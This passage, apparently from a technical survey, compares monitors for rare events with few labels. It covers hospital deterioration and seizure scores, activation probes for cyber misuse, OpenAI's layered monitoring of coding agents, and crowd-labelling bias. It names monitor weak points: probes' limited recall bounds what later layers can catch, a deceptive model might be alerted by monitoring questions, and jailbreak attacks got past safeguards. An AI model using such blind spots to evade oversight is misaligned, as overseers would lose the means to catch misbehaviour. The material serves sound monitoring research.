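These results cover averages, linear probes and small neural networks that read one token at a time. An attention probe over the whole request might do better. None of the results use fewer than 100 labels per class, so they don't cover a builder with only ten positives. But nothing suggests that activations would gain an advantage over sentence embeddings with even fewer labels, and a builder can test both on the same cases with little work.

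### How far spam and instructed lies stand in for rare misbehaviour

Spam, harassment and harmful requests all appear in text that the model reads. AI companies most want to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, possibly while its output looks normal. A text classifier can't detect misbehaviour that leaves no sign in the text, so the sentence embeddings' good results on harmful requests might not apply here. The probes' results might not apply either, because no one knows whether a model represents its own deception as clearly as it represents spam.

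The dishonesty task is closer, since the model itself writes the false answer and has shown that it can give the right one. But the prompt pressures the model to answer falsely. A probe could do well partly by detecting that pressure, which would be missing if a model lied unprompted.

The factual questions that Tillman and Mossing used avoid this problem. GPT-4o answered them without being told to be wrong, and every kind of probe spotted its errors much better than GPT-4o did when asked. This is the best sign in these studies that activations can reveal something about a model's output that it doesn't report. But the errors were unintentional, and they weren't rare, since half of the training answers were wrong.

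Ten positives in an experiment are also more useful than ten in practice. Tyagi and Heimersheim drew theirs at random from a large collection of spam, and the test emails came from the same collection. Ten known cases of real misbehaviour would be the ones somebody happened to notice, and several might come from a single incident. A probe trained on them could learn the details of that incident and miss the next one. The argument for using many negatives still applies, because it depends mainly on the numbers of cases, but the gains in AUC and recall could be much smaller.

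None of these experiments involved a model that was trying to avoid detection. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a study of probes that detect users' hacking attempts, lists this as an open question, especially if developers also use the probe's scores in training. The method that saves the most labels may be the most vulnerable to such a model. Tillman and Mossing warn that its question about misbehaviour could alert a deceptive model to the monitoring and lead it to cover for its earlier output. An ordinary probe on the original conversation gives no such signal, but it needs more labels.

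## Monitors in use in hospitals and at AI companies

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate seriously during their stay, and delays in moving them to more intensive care are associated with more deaths. Many hospitals therefore calculate an early warning score for each patient on an ordinary ward and alert a nurse or doctor when the score gets too high. Some scores are simple enough to add up by hand, while others come from models trained on hundreds of thousands of admissions.

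### Adding up vital signs

The Royal College of Physicians in London introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012. It scores seven measurements, giving each more points the further it is from normal.

| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 |
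| Heart rate | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

A score of 5 usually calls for an urgent review and a score of 7 for an emergency response. If this patient's breathing slowed to 20 breaths per minute, it would add no points and the total would fall to 5. NEWS does not account for trends, so a blood pressure of 115 adds no points even if it was 170 a few hours earlier. But the points are the same everywhere, so a hospital can start using NEWS without any labelled cases of its own.

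### Six scores at seven hospital campuses

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. Three were simple points scores: NEWS, its successor NEWS2, and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three were proprietary: eCART (which uses boosted trees), the Rothman Index, and the Deterioration Index from Epic, which sells electronic record systems. The outcome to predict was a direct transfer from a ward to intensive care, or death on the ward, within 24 hours of a score. This happened in 4.6% of stays, but only about 1.1% of readings were taken in the 24 hours before such an event.

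Because the scores use different scales, Edelson and colleagues matched each score's thresholds to those of NEWS. They set the moderate-risk threshold to have about the same recall as a NEWS of 5, and the high-risk threshold to have about the same false-alarm rate as a NEWS of 7.

| Score | AUC | Real alarms, moderate risk | Recall, high risk | Real alarms, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 42.5% | 23.3% |
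| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 30.5% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 31.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 27.9% | 16.6% |
| Epic index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 24.2% | 14.5% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 27.6% | 16.9% |

eCART, the boosted-tree model, did best. Per 1,000 readings, it raised 33 alarms to catch between five and six real cases, while NEWS raised 60 and the Epic index 89 to catch as many. Over whole stays, eCART and NEWS both caught 84% of the patients who deteriorated, but NEWS flagged 41,540 more patients, or about 24 more a day across the seven campuses.

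NEWS also did better than the other two proprietary scores. Its AUC was nearly the same as the Rothman Index's, but more of its alarms were real. Even MEWS, which had the lowest AUC, caught more cases than the Epic index at the high-risk threshold, with slightly fewer false alarms. The AUC depends on how a score ranks all patients, including the large majority whom nobody would consider flagging, so a monitor can have a higher AUC and still do worse among the few highest-scoring patients.

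At the high-risk threshold, the median lead time from the first alarm to the event was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS, 1 for the Epic index and 0 for the Rothman Index. Edelson and colleagues counted a missed event as a lead time of zero, so the last two medians mostly reflect how many events those scores missed, rather than how early their alarms came. The Rothman Index missed 52.5% of events at this threshold, so its median had to be zero however early it flagged the rest. The Epic index missed 46%, so its median of one hour is close to the shortest lead times among the events it caught.

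A long lead time isn't always an advantage. At the moderate-risk threshold, the median lead time was 31 hours for NEWS and 22 for eCART, but NEWS flagged many more patients. A monitor that raises more alarms is more likely to raise one early in a patient's stay, perhaps for an unrelated reason.

Epic also sells a model for predicting sepsis. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. It flagged 18% of stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before use, which only hospitals with enough labelled cases can do.

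By the time of the Yale study, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared eCART and the Rothman Index but not the Epic index, the most widely available of such scores. A hospital choosing a monitor therefore couldn't rely on popularity or regulatory clearance to predict which one would beat NEWS.

### The data behind eCART

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) describes the development of the version of eCART that Edelson and colleagues tested. Churpek, Carey and colleagues trained it on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois. A hospital with 20,000 ward admissions a year would need 45 years to collect that many. The data included 32,320 transfers to intensive care, or about 330 for each of the model's 97 predictors. In Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues' simulation, boosting overtook logistic regression at about 27 events per predictor, so eCART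 probably had far more data than it needed to benefit from boosted trees.

Churpek and colleagues divided each hospital stay into eight-hour blocks and used the data at the start of each block to predict whether the patient would deteriorate during it. They discarded enough negative blocks to make half the training data positive. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that extra negatives helped probes trained on ten or fewer positives, but discarding negatives does much less harm when there are tens of thousands of positives.

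The final score runs from 0 to 100 and is easy to mistake for a percentage risk. At Yale, 23% of readings of 97 or more were followed by an event within 24 hours. In Churpek and colleagues' larger test, the figure was 14%.

That test covered 1,769,461 past admissions to 21 hospitals in other states. The AUC was 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS. An earlier version of eCART, a logistic regression fitted to hospital data, had an AUC of 0.775, hardly better than NEWS. The new version uses boosted trees and did much better, but it also had other advantages, such as more recent training data, so the gain can't all be credited to its flexibility. Its most important predictors were the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours, the amount of oxygen given, the lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours, and heart rate. NEWS uses the same vital signs, but only their latest values.

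Churpek and colleagues then ran eCART on live data from 205,946 new admissions to the same 21 hospitals. This is a harder test than replaying old records, because results can arrive late and the data may contain errors that staff correct later. eCART's AUC was 0.828, almost the same as before. The researchers calculated NEWS afterwards for comparison, and its AUC was 0.767. In the older data, eCART's AUC was at least 0.81 in every patient group they checked, defined by age, sex, race or medical condition.

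This is strong evidence that a flexible monitor can beat a points score when the training data contain tens of thousands of positives. Researchers affiliated with AgileMD, which sells eCART, worked on both studies, so an independent comparison would still be useful.

### When staff act on alarms

A ward monitor can change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. If the staff prevent this in eight cases, only 12 alarms will count as correct, and the monitor will look worse than it is. If the staff also move ten of the other 80 patients to intensive care as a precaution, and researchers count those transfers as deterioration, the total will rise to 22 and the monitor will look better, even though its predictions are the same.

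At Yale, about four-fifths of the positives involved a transfer to intensive care, which is a decision made by staff. Rapid-response nurses at four of the seven campuses received mobile alerts during the study. Edelson and colleagues cite research in which an earlier version of eCART led to more and earlier transfers and more frequent checks of vital signs, and was associated with lower mortality. Hospitals want these effects, but they make later records a less reliable guide to what would have happened without a monitor.

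Staff also affect the inputs, because doctors tend to order blood gas and lactate tests for patients who are already deteriorating. Churpek and colleagues therefore let eCART use a result for only 24 hours and then treat it as missing. The existence of a recent result can still indicate that a doctor was worried. An alarm based partly on that signal may be correct without giving the doctor new information. A fairer measure of eCART's value would count only patients whom staff had not yet recognised as ill.

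AUCs also vary between hospitals. At the Yale campus with the oldest patients, the AUC was 0.78 for NEWS and 0.73 for the Epic index, while at another campus it was 0.87 and 0.86. These differences are much larger than the overall gap of 0.02 between the two scores, so AUCs from different hospitals can't show which score is better. Comparing scores on the same patients is more reliable. At all seven campuses, eCART did best and NEWS did better than the Epic index. NEWS did better than the Rothman Index at three campuses, worse at three, and the same at the seventh.

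Some differences come from record-keeping. In Churpek and colleagues' data, one health system often lacked records of mental status and another lacked detailed white blood cell counts. Many such gaps can affect a model with 97 inputs. NEWS has only seven inputs, but a missing record of consciousness would remove one worth up to three points.

### How 2HELPS2B assigns its points

For seizures, the expensive part is often the recording and its interpretation. 2HELPS2B uses the first hour of an EEG to decide how long to continue monitoring. Its six items are:

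| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or regularly repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating or rhythmic pattern on one side of the brain, or separate repeating patterns on both | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity, lasting less than ten seconds, that may be the start of a seizure | 2 |

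Struck and colleagues derived the score in 2017 from about 5,400 recordings of hospital patients. They used a method by Ustun and Rudin that looks for whole-number points directly. If xᵢⱼ is 1 when recording i has feature j and 0 otherwise, the recording's sum is

sᵢ = b + Σⱼ λⱼxᵢⱼ,

where each λⱼ must be a whole number within a small range. The method finds the points that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of features with non-zero points),

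where yᵢ is 1 for a recording with a seizure and −1 for one without. The first part is the average error of a logistic regression. The second charges a fixed price for each item on the checklist. If C is 0.005, a feature has to reduce the average error by more than 0.005 to earn a place.

With 20 candidate features and points from −5 to 5, there are 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, combinations, too many for a computer to try them all. The method instead calculates the lowest error that any score in a large group could have, and discards the whole group if that is higher than the error of a score it has already found. When the search finishes, it has proved that no score in the allowed range fits the training data better than the one it returns. With only ten positives, that score could still rely on accidental patterns.

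The published risks closely follow p = 1/(1 + e^(3 − s)), where s is now the total number of points. The formula gives a risk of 5% for a score of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2 and 50% for 3. Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7. The recommended monitoring time is one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for 1 and at least 24 hours for 2 or more. A patient with an earlier seizure and a slow repeating pattern on one side of the brain scores 2, so the recommended time is at least 24 hours.

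### Testing 2HELPS2B on short recordings

Many hospitals lack the staff or equipment for continuous EEG. Hsiao and colleagues therefore applied 2HELPS2B to routine recordings from a Taiwanese intensive care unit, which usually lasted 20 to 30 minutes. They excluded 26 recordings that already showed a seizure. Of the remaining 644, 86 were followed by a seizure within 24 hours. The score had an AUC of 0.88. A score of 2 or more identified 70% of the recordings that preceded a seizure, with a false-alarm rate of 12%.

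Much of this performance came from seizure history, the only item that doesn't require an EEG. Of the 86 positives, 79 had a history of seizures, compared with 216 of the 558 negatives. That item alone gives an AUC of (0.919 + 0.613)/2, or 0.77. The EEG patterns added about 0.11. This is a substantial gain, but it depends on an expert's reading. Epilepsy specialists reviewed the recordings retrospectively, and Hsiao and colleagues did not compare the specialists' readings with the original reports that doctors had used for treatment. The score might perform less well with hurried readings.

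No patient with a score of 0 had a recorded seizure in the next 24 hours. About 300 recordings had this score, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the risk of a seizure in that period. But that limit applies only to seizures that staff noticed. The hospital had no continuous EEG, and Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge that it could have missed seizures without obvious movements, which continuous monitoring is meant to detect.

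Treatment also affects these results. Half of the recordings came from patients already taking antiseizure drugs, and doctors intensified treatment after about 40% of the recordings for which Hsiao and colleagues analysed treatment changes. The measured risk at each score therefore depends on how that hospital treated its patients, and a hospital that treated fewer patients might see more seizures at the same score.

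*Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, a 2026 study from Ecuador, examines the score's link to recovery rather than its ability to predict seizures. The study included 33 patients who remained unconscious after doctors stopped sedation. Four of the nine with scores of 2 or more showed no improvement, compared with one of the other 24. One neurophysiologist read every recording, so the study can't show whether another expert would have given the same scores. Given that limitation and the fact that only five patients showed no improvement, the evidence is too weak for a hospital to use the score to predict recovery.

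### Shorter monitoring in Texas

Even a score that predicts well can have little effect if doctors ignore it. In January 2025, three hospital campuses in Texas added a 2HELPS2B template to their EEG reports that shows the patient's score, risk and recommended monitoring time. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* compares the four months after this change with the two months before it.

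| Score | Hours before | Hours after | Recommended hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26 | 24 |

Monitoring time fell at every score, but patients with a score of 0 still spent 16 times as long on the monitor as recommended. The reported overall reduction is 22.5%, which matches the fall from 28 hours in December to 21.7 in February. Across all patients with scores of 0 to 2, the average fell from 26.6 to 22.6 hours, or 15%. Scores were higher in the second period, and with the same mix of scores in both periods the reduction would have been about 19%. There was no comparison group, so some of the reduction may have had other causes.

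Doctors had good reason to make some of the long recordings. Many of the low-risk patients with more than 24 hours of monitoring had suffered a cardiac arrest, and doctors may have used the EEG to judge their chances of recovery. The score was not designed for that purpose. The researchers also doubt whether it is as reliable for heavily sedated patients, because sedatives can change the EEG.

None of the 101 patients with scores of 0 to 2 in the second period had a seizure during monitoring. The published risks predict about 17 seizures in such a group, so the low-risk patients in Texas must have differed from those in the original data, received treatment that prevented seizures, or had undetected seizures. All 18 adults with higher scores had seizures, although the published risks imply that half of patients with a score of 3 should have none. Experts may sometimes have known about a seizure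 when they assigned the score, which could explain why the scores separated the two groups so cleanly.

It is also hard to show that stopping early is safe, because the hospital can't detect hidden seizures after removing the electrodes. The researchers reviewed patients' charts and found no visible seizures later in the stay, but they acknowledge they can't rule out hidden ones. To find out, a hospital would have to keep monitoring a random sample of low-risk patients for the usual time.

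The score does not replace experts. In Texas, epilepsy specialists still read the first part of every recording and filled in the template. The score gave doctors with little EEG training a recommendation they could understand, and a transparent score works well for this purpose.

### Probes on Gemini's traffic

AI companies have far more cases to monitor than hospitals do, so computing costs matter more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's prompt, but don't examine its answers. The work informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

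Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled short harmful requests, and labelled harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. The researchers added ordinary user traffic, with personal information removed, as harmless material. They created longer conversations and prompts artificially. The experts' judgement therefore defines what counts as harmful, much as an epilepsy specialist's reading defines the items of 2HELPS2B.

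Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A basic linear probe averages the scores of all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the score of a long prompt. Suppose the request's ten tokens score 5 and the other 990 tokens score −1. The average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, and the prompt looks harmless. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest, which is 5 in this example.

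Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because one window among a million harmless tokens may score high by accident. A probe that picked out the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%. The next table compares the selected probe with the basic probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked directly whether a request is harmful.

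| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Suspicious but harmless requests flagged | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Basic linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The selected probe was trained only on short examples, but its better way of combining token scores largely made up for the lack of long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest validation error, which typically reduced the test error by only 0.3 percentage points. Switching from the basic probe to the best design helped much more, reducing the error from 6.4% to 2.5%. Another random start often did much better on the test data than the one they had picked, the same problem that D'Amour and colleagues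 found in image classifiers.

To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the share of harmful requests missed, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless requests that look suspicious. Because these weights apply to rates and harmful requests are rare, a single miss counts for much more than a single false alarm on ordinary traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a million prompts would contain 100 harmful ones. A rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate would add about 10,000 false alarms, and a rise of ten points in the miss rate would add ten misses. These two changes are equally bad under the weights, so one miss would be as serious as 1,000 false alarms.

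Some of the test sets are small. The percentages for harmless multi-turn security conversations are consistent with a set of 61. The selected probe flagged 11.5% of these, which would be seven conversations, giving a 95% interval from about 5% to 22%. Google can draw on enormous amounts of ordinary traffic, but someone still has to write or check each example that tests a difficult distinction.

### Combining cheap and expensive monitors

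Running the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to check each prompt. Kramár and colleagues combined the two much as McKenzie and colleagues did, using the language model only for prompts whose probe scores fell between two thresholds. In a series of filters, by contrast, every prompt the cheap monitor flags goes to the expensive one.

One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than either monitor alone. The two can do better together because they make different mistakes, as the table shows. The margins of error were wide, though, and the 8% comes from a test set with many harmful and suspicious requests. In ordinary traffic, where most prompts have nothing to do with hacking, the share in the uncertain range could be much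 lower.

The main results all come from prepared test sets. They don't include how many alarms the probe raises in live use, how many of those alarms are correct, or what Google does with a user whose prompt the probe flags. So researchers outside Google can judge the design, but they can't tell how well the deployed system works.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system in use in March 2026 ran GPT-5.4 Thinking over each agent's reasoning and tool use after the session ended. It looked for conduct that conflicted with the user's intentions or the company's security rules and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a review can find a problem and help prevent the next one, but it comes too late to stop an agent during the session.

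By October, OpenAI had a system with four layers: activation probes, a language model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings, with the aim of intervening before an incident gets worse.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a company would use several layers. Suppose a probe reads 10 million transcripts and passes on 1%. A language model reads those 100,000 and passes on 2%, and an agent investigates the remaining 2,000. If the language model costs one unit per transcript, the probe 1/10,000 of a unit and the agent 100 units, the total cost is

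1,000 + 100,000 + 200,000 = 301,000 units.

Reading every transcript with the language model would cost 10 million units, about 33 times as much.

The weakness of this arrangement is that transcripts the probe drops never reach the later layers. If the probe's recall is 60%, the whole system's recall can't exceed 60%, however good the investigating agent is. Lowering the probe's threshold so that it passes on 5% of transcripts would add 400,000 units for the language model. If the number of full investigations stayed the same, the total would still be only 7% of the units needed to read everything. A company with few known positives should set the first threshold low, because it can't measure the probe's recall precisely and extra reviews add relatively little to the total.

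OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Each provides a different kind of label. Recorded incidents are real, but somebody had to notice them first. OpenAI found that its earlier monitor flagged everything employees had reported, along with other cases. This shows that the monitor could find what people notice, but not how much both had missed. Simulated attacks can supply as many positives as the company wants, though real misbehaviour may look different. An audit can find cases that neither the monitor nor the employees noticed, if it includes transcripts that no layer flagged.

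Users can be another source of labels. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method at OpenAI in which a reasoning model infers what went wrong from users' responses to ChatGPT. A complaint costs the company nothing and can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to look for. But users can only complain about failures they recognise, so a conversation may contain no sign that a convincing answer was false.

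Missed cases are a more serious problem at AI companies than on hospital wards. When NEWS misses a patient who then dies or goes to intensive care, the hospital still records the event, and researchers can count the miss years later. If an AI agent breaks a rule and no monitor or employee notices, there may be no later event that reveals it. The transcript stays in the company's files as an apparent negative, and the company may even train the next monitor on it.

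## Studies of how labels for rare events are made

Labelling more cases can correct some of the errors that earlier monitors leave in the training data, and a builder no longer needs a specialist to read every case. A crowd of amateurs can label images, a language model can apply a written policy to transcripts, and general medical knowledge can partly replace an expert's notes on each patient. These methods supply many more labels, but they also introduce errors, several of which get worse as positives get rarer.

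### Why people miss rare positives

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and baggage screening. It happens partly because a labeller who is unsure about an image can guess better by using the base rate. Seeing the image multiplies the odds that it is positive by a factor, which is how many times more common such images are among positives than among negatives. If half of all images are positive, the odds start at 1, and "positive" is the better guess whenever the factor is above 1. If 10% are positive, the odds start at 1/9, and the factor has to be above 9. When positives are rare, a labeller who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore call most borderline images negative. This policy suits a monitor's builder poorly, because the builder may mind a miss much more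 than a false alarm.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for blasts, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. When 10% of the images showed blasts, students missed 51% of them. A majority vote among seven students reduced most kinds of error in these experiments, but it made this one worse. If each labeller independently recognises a blast with probability p, a majority of three recognises it with probability

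p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is less than p whenever p is below 0.5. With p = 0.4, a majority of three catches 35% of blasts and a majority of seven catches 29%. Buying more labels per image would then make the labels more consistent and more often wrong.

### Feedback and recalibration on a labelling platform

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images in each contest had known answers, which the platform used to give feedback and rank the contestants. The rest needed labels, and 20% of these showed blasts. The researchers divided users at random into four groups, and 290 people took part. Depending on the group, blasts made up 20% or 50% of the images with feedback, and contestants gave either a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

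Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, although the images to be labelled were the same. When only 20% of the feedback images were blasts, individuals missed 35% to 40% of blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of normal cells. Combining nine yes-or-no votes per image still missed 28% of blasts. Averaging nine probability estimates missed far fewer, because an estimate of 40% raises the average more than one of 5%, whereas a vote counts both as no.

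The researchers also used the feedback images to recalibrate the probabilities, with the same two-number formula that hospitals use to adapt a risk model to local patients. Recalibrating each person separately raised the individual miss rate to 58%. The two numbers were hard to estimate because a contestant who labelled the minimum of 200 images had seen only about 67 with known answers, including about 13 blasts. Also, when only 20% of images show blasts, an amateur with weak evidence should rarely give a probability above 50%.

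Averaging these cautious answers still gave probabilities that were too low. About three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed blasts. If nine people had each independently raised their estimate from a base rate of 20% to 35%, their combined evidence would justify a probability above 99%. The actual share was lower than that because people tend to make the same mistakes. Recalibrating the averages corrected the underestimates and reduced the miss rate to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

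This second recalibration didn't change which images ranked highest. It had the same effect on misses as lowering the threshold at which an average counts as positive. The crowd had already ranked the images well, and the known answers showed where to set the threshold.

Epping and colleagues trained neural networks on each set of labels and tested them against experts' answers on other images. The errors in the labels mostly carried over to the networks. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels from the 20% group missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. Among networks trained on labels from groups with 20% feedback, those that used the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest blasts. Every network was less well calibrated than its training labels, so a builder would have to recalibrate the finished monitor as well.

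These remedies require positives that someone has already identified. The researchers had 116 blasts, labelled by three specialists, to use for feedback. A builder with only ten would have to show the same ones repeatedly, and contestants might memorise them. A base rate of 20% is also high compared with that of most events in this field. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, which makes DiagnosUs.

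### Experts with different thresholds

Such studies treat specialists' answers as the truth, but specialists also disagree. In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), 30 experts sorted ten-second EEG segments into six categories, including seizures and several kinds of repeating pattern. Across 50,697 segments, pairs of experts agreed 52% of the time on average. Most of the variation came from experts using different thresholds, rather than from differences in how well they could tell the patterns apart. An expert who reported more seizures caught more real ones and raised more false alarms, as a monitor does when its builder lowers the threshold.

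When events are rare, differences in experts' thresholds for calling a case positive can change the number of positives several times over. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026), five to seven experts read 604 EEGs for prolonged or nearly continuous seizure activity. Eight were positive by majority vote of the whole group. Panels of three experts, a common standard for such studies, found between 4 and 18, depending on who was on the panel. One expert recognised only one of the whole group's eight positives and flagged no other recordings, while another recognised all eight but also flagged 14% of the other recordings.

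At least 80% of the experts agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings, but only two of those 582 were positive, so the experts were divided over six of the eight positives. A builder who keeps only the recordings with at least that much agreement would discard most of the positives and make the monitor's task look easier than it is.

Alsherbini and colleagues used these readings to test a seizure monitor made by Ceribell, which employs some of the researchers. It caught seven of the eight positives, or 88%, with a 95% interval from 47% to nearly 100%. When panels of three supplied the labels, its median recall on the same recordings was 71%, so the difference came from the labels.

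Measuring how much experts disagree about a rare event requires enough examples of it. In *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development*, the reliability of experts' readings was 0.98 for isolated discharges, where 1 is perfect agreement. For three rarer patterns, it was about zero, probably because so few of the 34 recordings contained them. The measure compares differences between recordings with differences between readers. If almost no recording has the pattern, one disputed case can bring the reliability close to zero, even when the readers agree on all the others.

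### A million labels from a language model

Reflection AI, an AI company, trained its Iris Cyber Probe without human labels. The probe, described in November 2026 in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, monitors conversations with AI agents for harmful hacking requests and harmful assistance. More than half of the 52,387 training conversations came from deployed systems. Others came from vendors or from a program in which one language model tried to get another to carry out harmful tasks. Positive examples were plentiful, since 24,322 of the conversations contained something harmful.

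A language model divides each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then works through a fixed graph of questions about each chunk, taking the earlier conversation into account. Network scanning, for example, is harmful only if its purpose is malicious, whereas stealing passwords is always harmful. If an answer is uncertain, the judge moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. It labels the chunk only if every outcome it can reach is the same.

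This produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks, 233,735 of them harmful. In the test data, the judge left fewer than one chunk in 1,000 unlabelled. So the rule about conflicting outcomes removed hardly any difficult cases, and the judge could still be consistently wrong about some of them.

The recurrent probe has about 350,000 parameters. It compresses each token's activations to 64 numbers and uses them to update a running memory, so its score depends on earlier messages as well as the current token. Reflection AI compared it with a simpler probe that scores each token separately. The two did about equally well with 10,000 labelled chunks, but the recurrent probe improved more with additional labels and was still improving at a million chunks. A builder with fewer than 10,000 labelled chunks therefore has little reason to prefer the recurrent probe.

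The next table compares probes with general-purpose language models that read the text and score each chunk in a single step. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag at most about 5% of harmless validation conversations.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (recurrent probe) | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
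| Simpler probe | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 (text) | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (text) | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (text) | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

Iris was much better than the text monitors at locating harm within a conversation, though it also flagged more harmless chunks. At this setting, it led Kimi K3 by only 1.5 percentage points in detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. At a stricter setting, which allowed 1% of harmless validation conversations to be flagged, it led by 80% to 65%.

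The same judge labelled the training and test data, so the probes could score higher by repeating its mistakes, while the text monitors were not trained on its labels. But some of the judge's mistakes counted against Iris. Within harmful conversations, Iris flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, and when the researchers read the flagged chunks, many appeared to contain harm the judge had missed.

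Tests with labels from other sources gave mixed results. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, Iris flagged 0.56% at the 5% setting, while the text monitors flagged between 0% and 0.09%. Iris scored every token, so it had many more chances to raise a false alarm than the text monitors, which read each session as a whole. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and Iris caught 94% of those, about one in 60 of its flags would be on a harmful session.

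An external test used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval. Iris had the highest overall AUC, at 0.962, but all three text monitors did better at false-alarm rates below 10%, which matter most in practice. With the thresholds from the 1% setting, GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62% of harmful requests and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones, while Iris caught 68% and flagged 2%. These were single requests, whereas Iris was trained on long conversations, so the result may reflect the change of task as well as the change of labels.

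Iris did well on recorded attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, whose own judge decided which attacks had succeeded. About 8.3% of 15,507 attacks got past the language model's safeguards, and only 0.56% also got past Iris by the end of the model's answer. But the attacker could not adapt to Iris, and Gray Swan had supplied some of the training conversations.

The source of the labels made a large difference. Reflection AI trained one version of Iris on about 325,000 chunks from its artificial attacks alone, and another on about 316,000 chunks that also included vendor conversations and deployment data. On conversations from the added sources, the mixed version had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the other. This AUC covers only false-alarm rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that chance is 0.5. The mixed version did slightly worse on artificial attacks.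 Even hundreds of thousands of artificial positives can't fully replace real ones, as was also the case with synthetic spam for probes.

Labelling every chunk may also be unnecessary. A similar probe trained with only one label per conversation was much worse at locating harm but slightly better at recognising harmful conversations. A company that sends whole conversations to a reviewer could therefore save most of the labelling cost.

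Only the labelling policy is readable in this system. Someone who disagrees with a label can look for the question that led to it, change the wording and have the judge label the data again. Nobody can read the probe's learned rule from its 350,000 parameters, and that rule may not match the policy, however clear the policy is. The policy also covers only the kinds of harm its writers thought of, so a million labels may include no examples of an unforeseen kind.

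### The cost of labelling concepts

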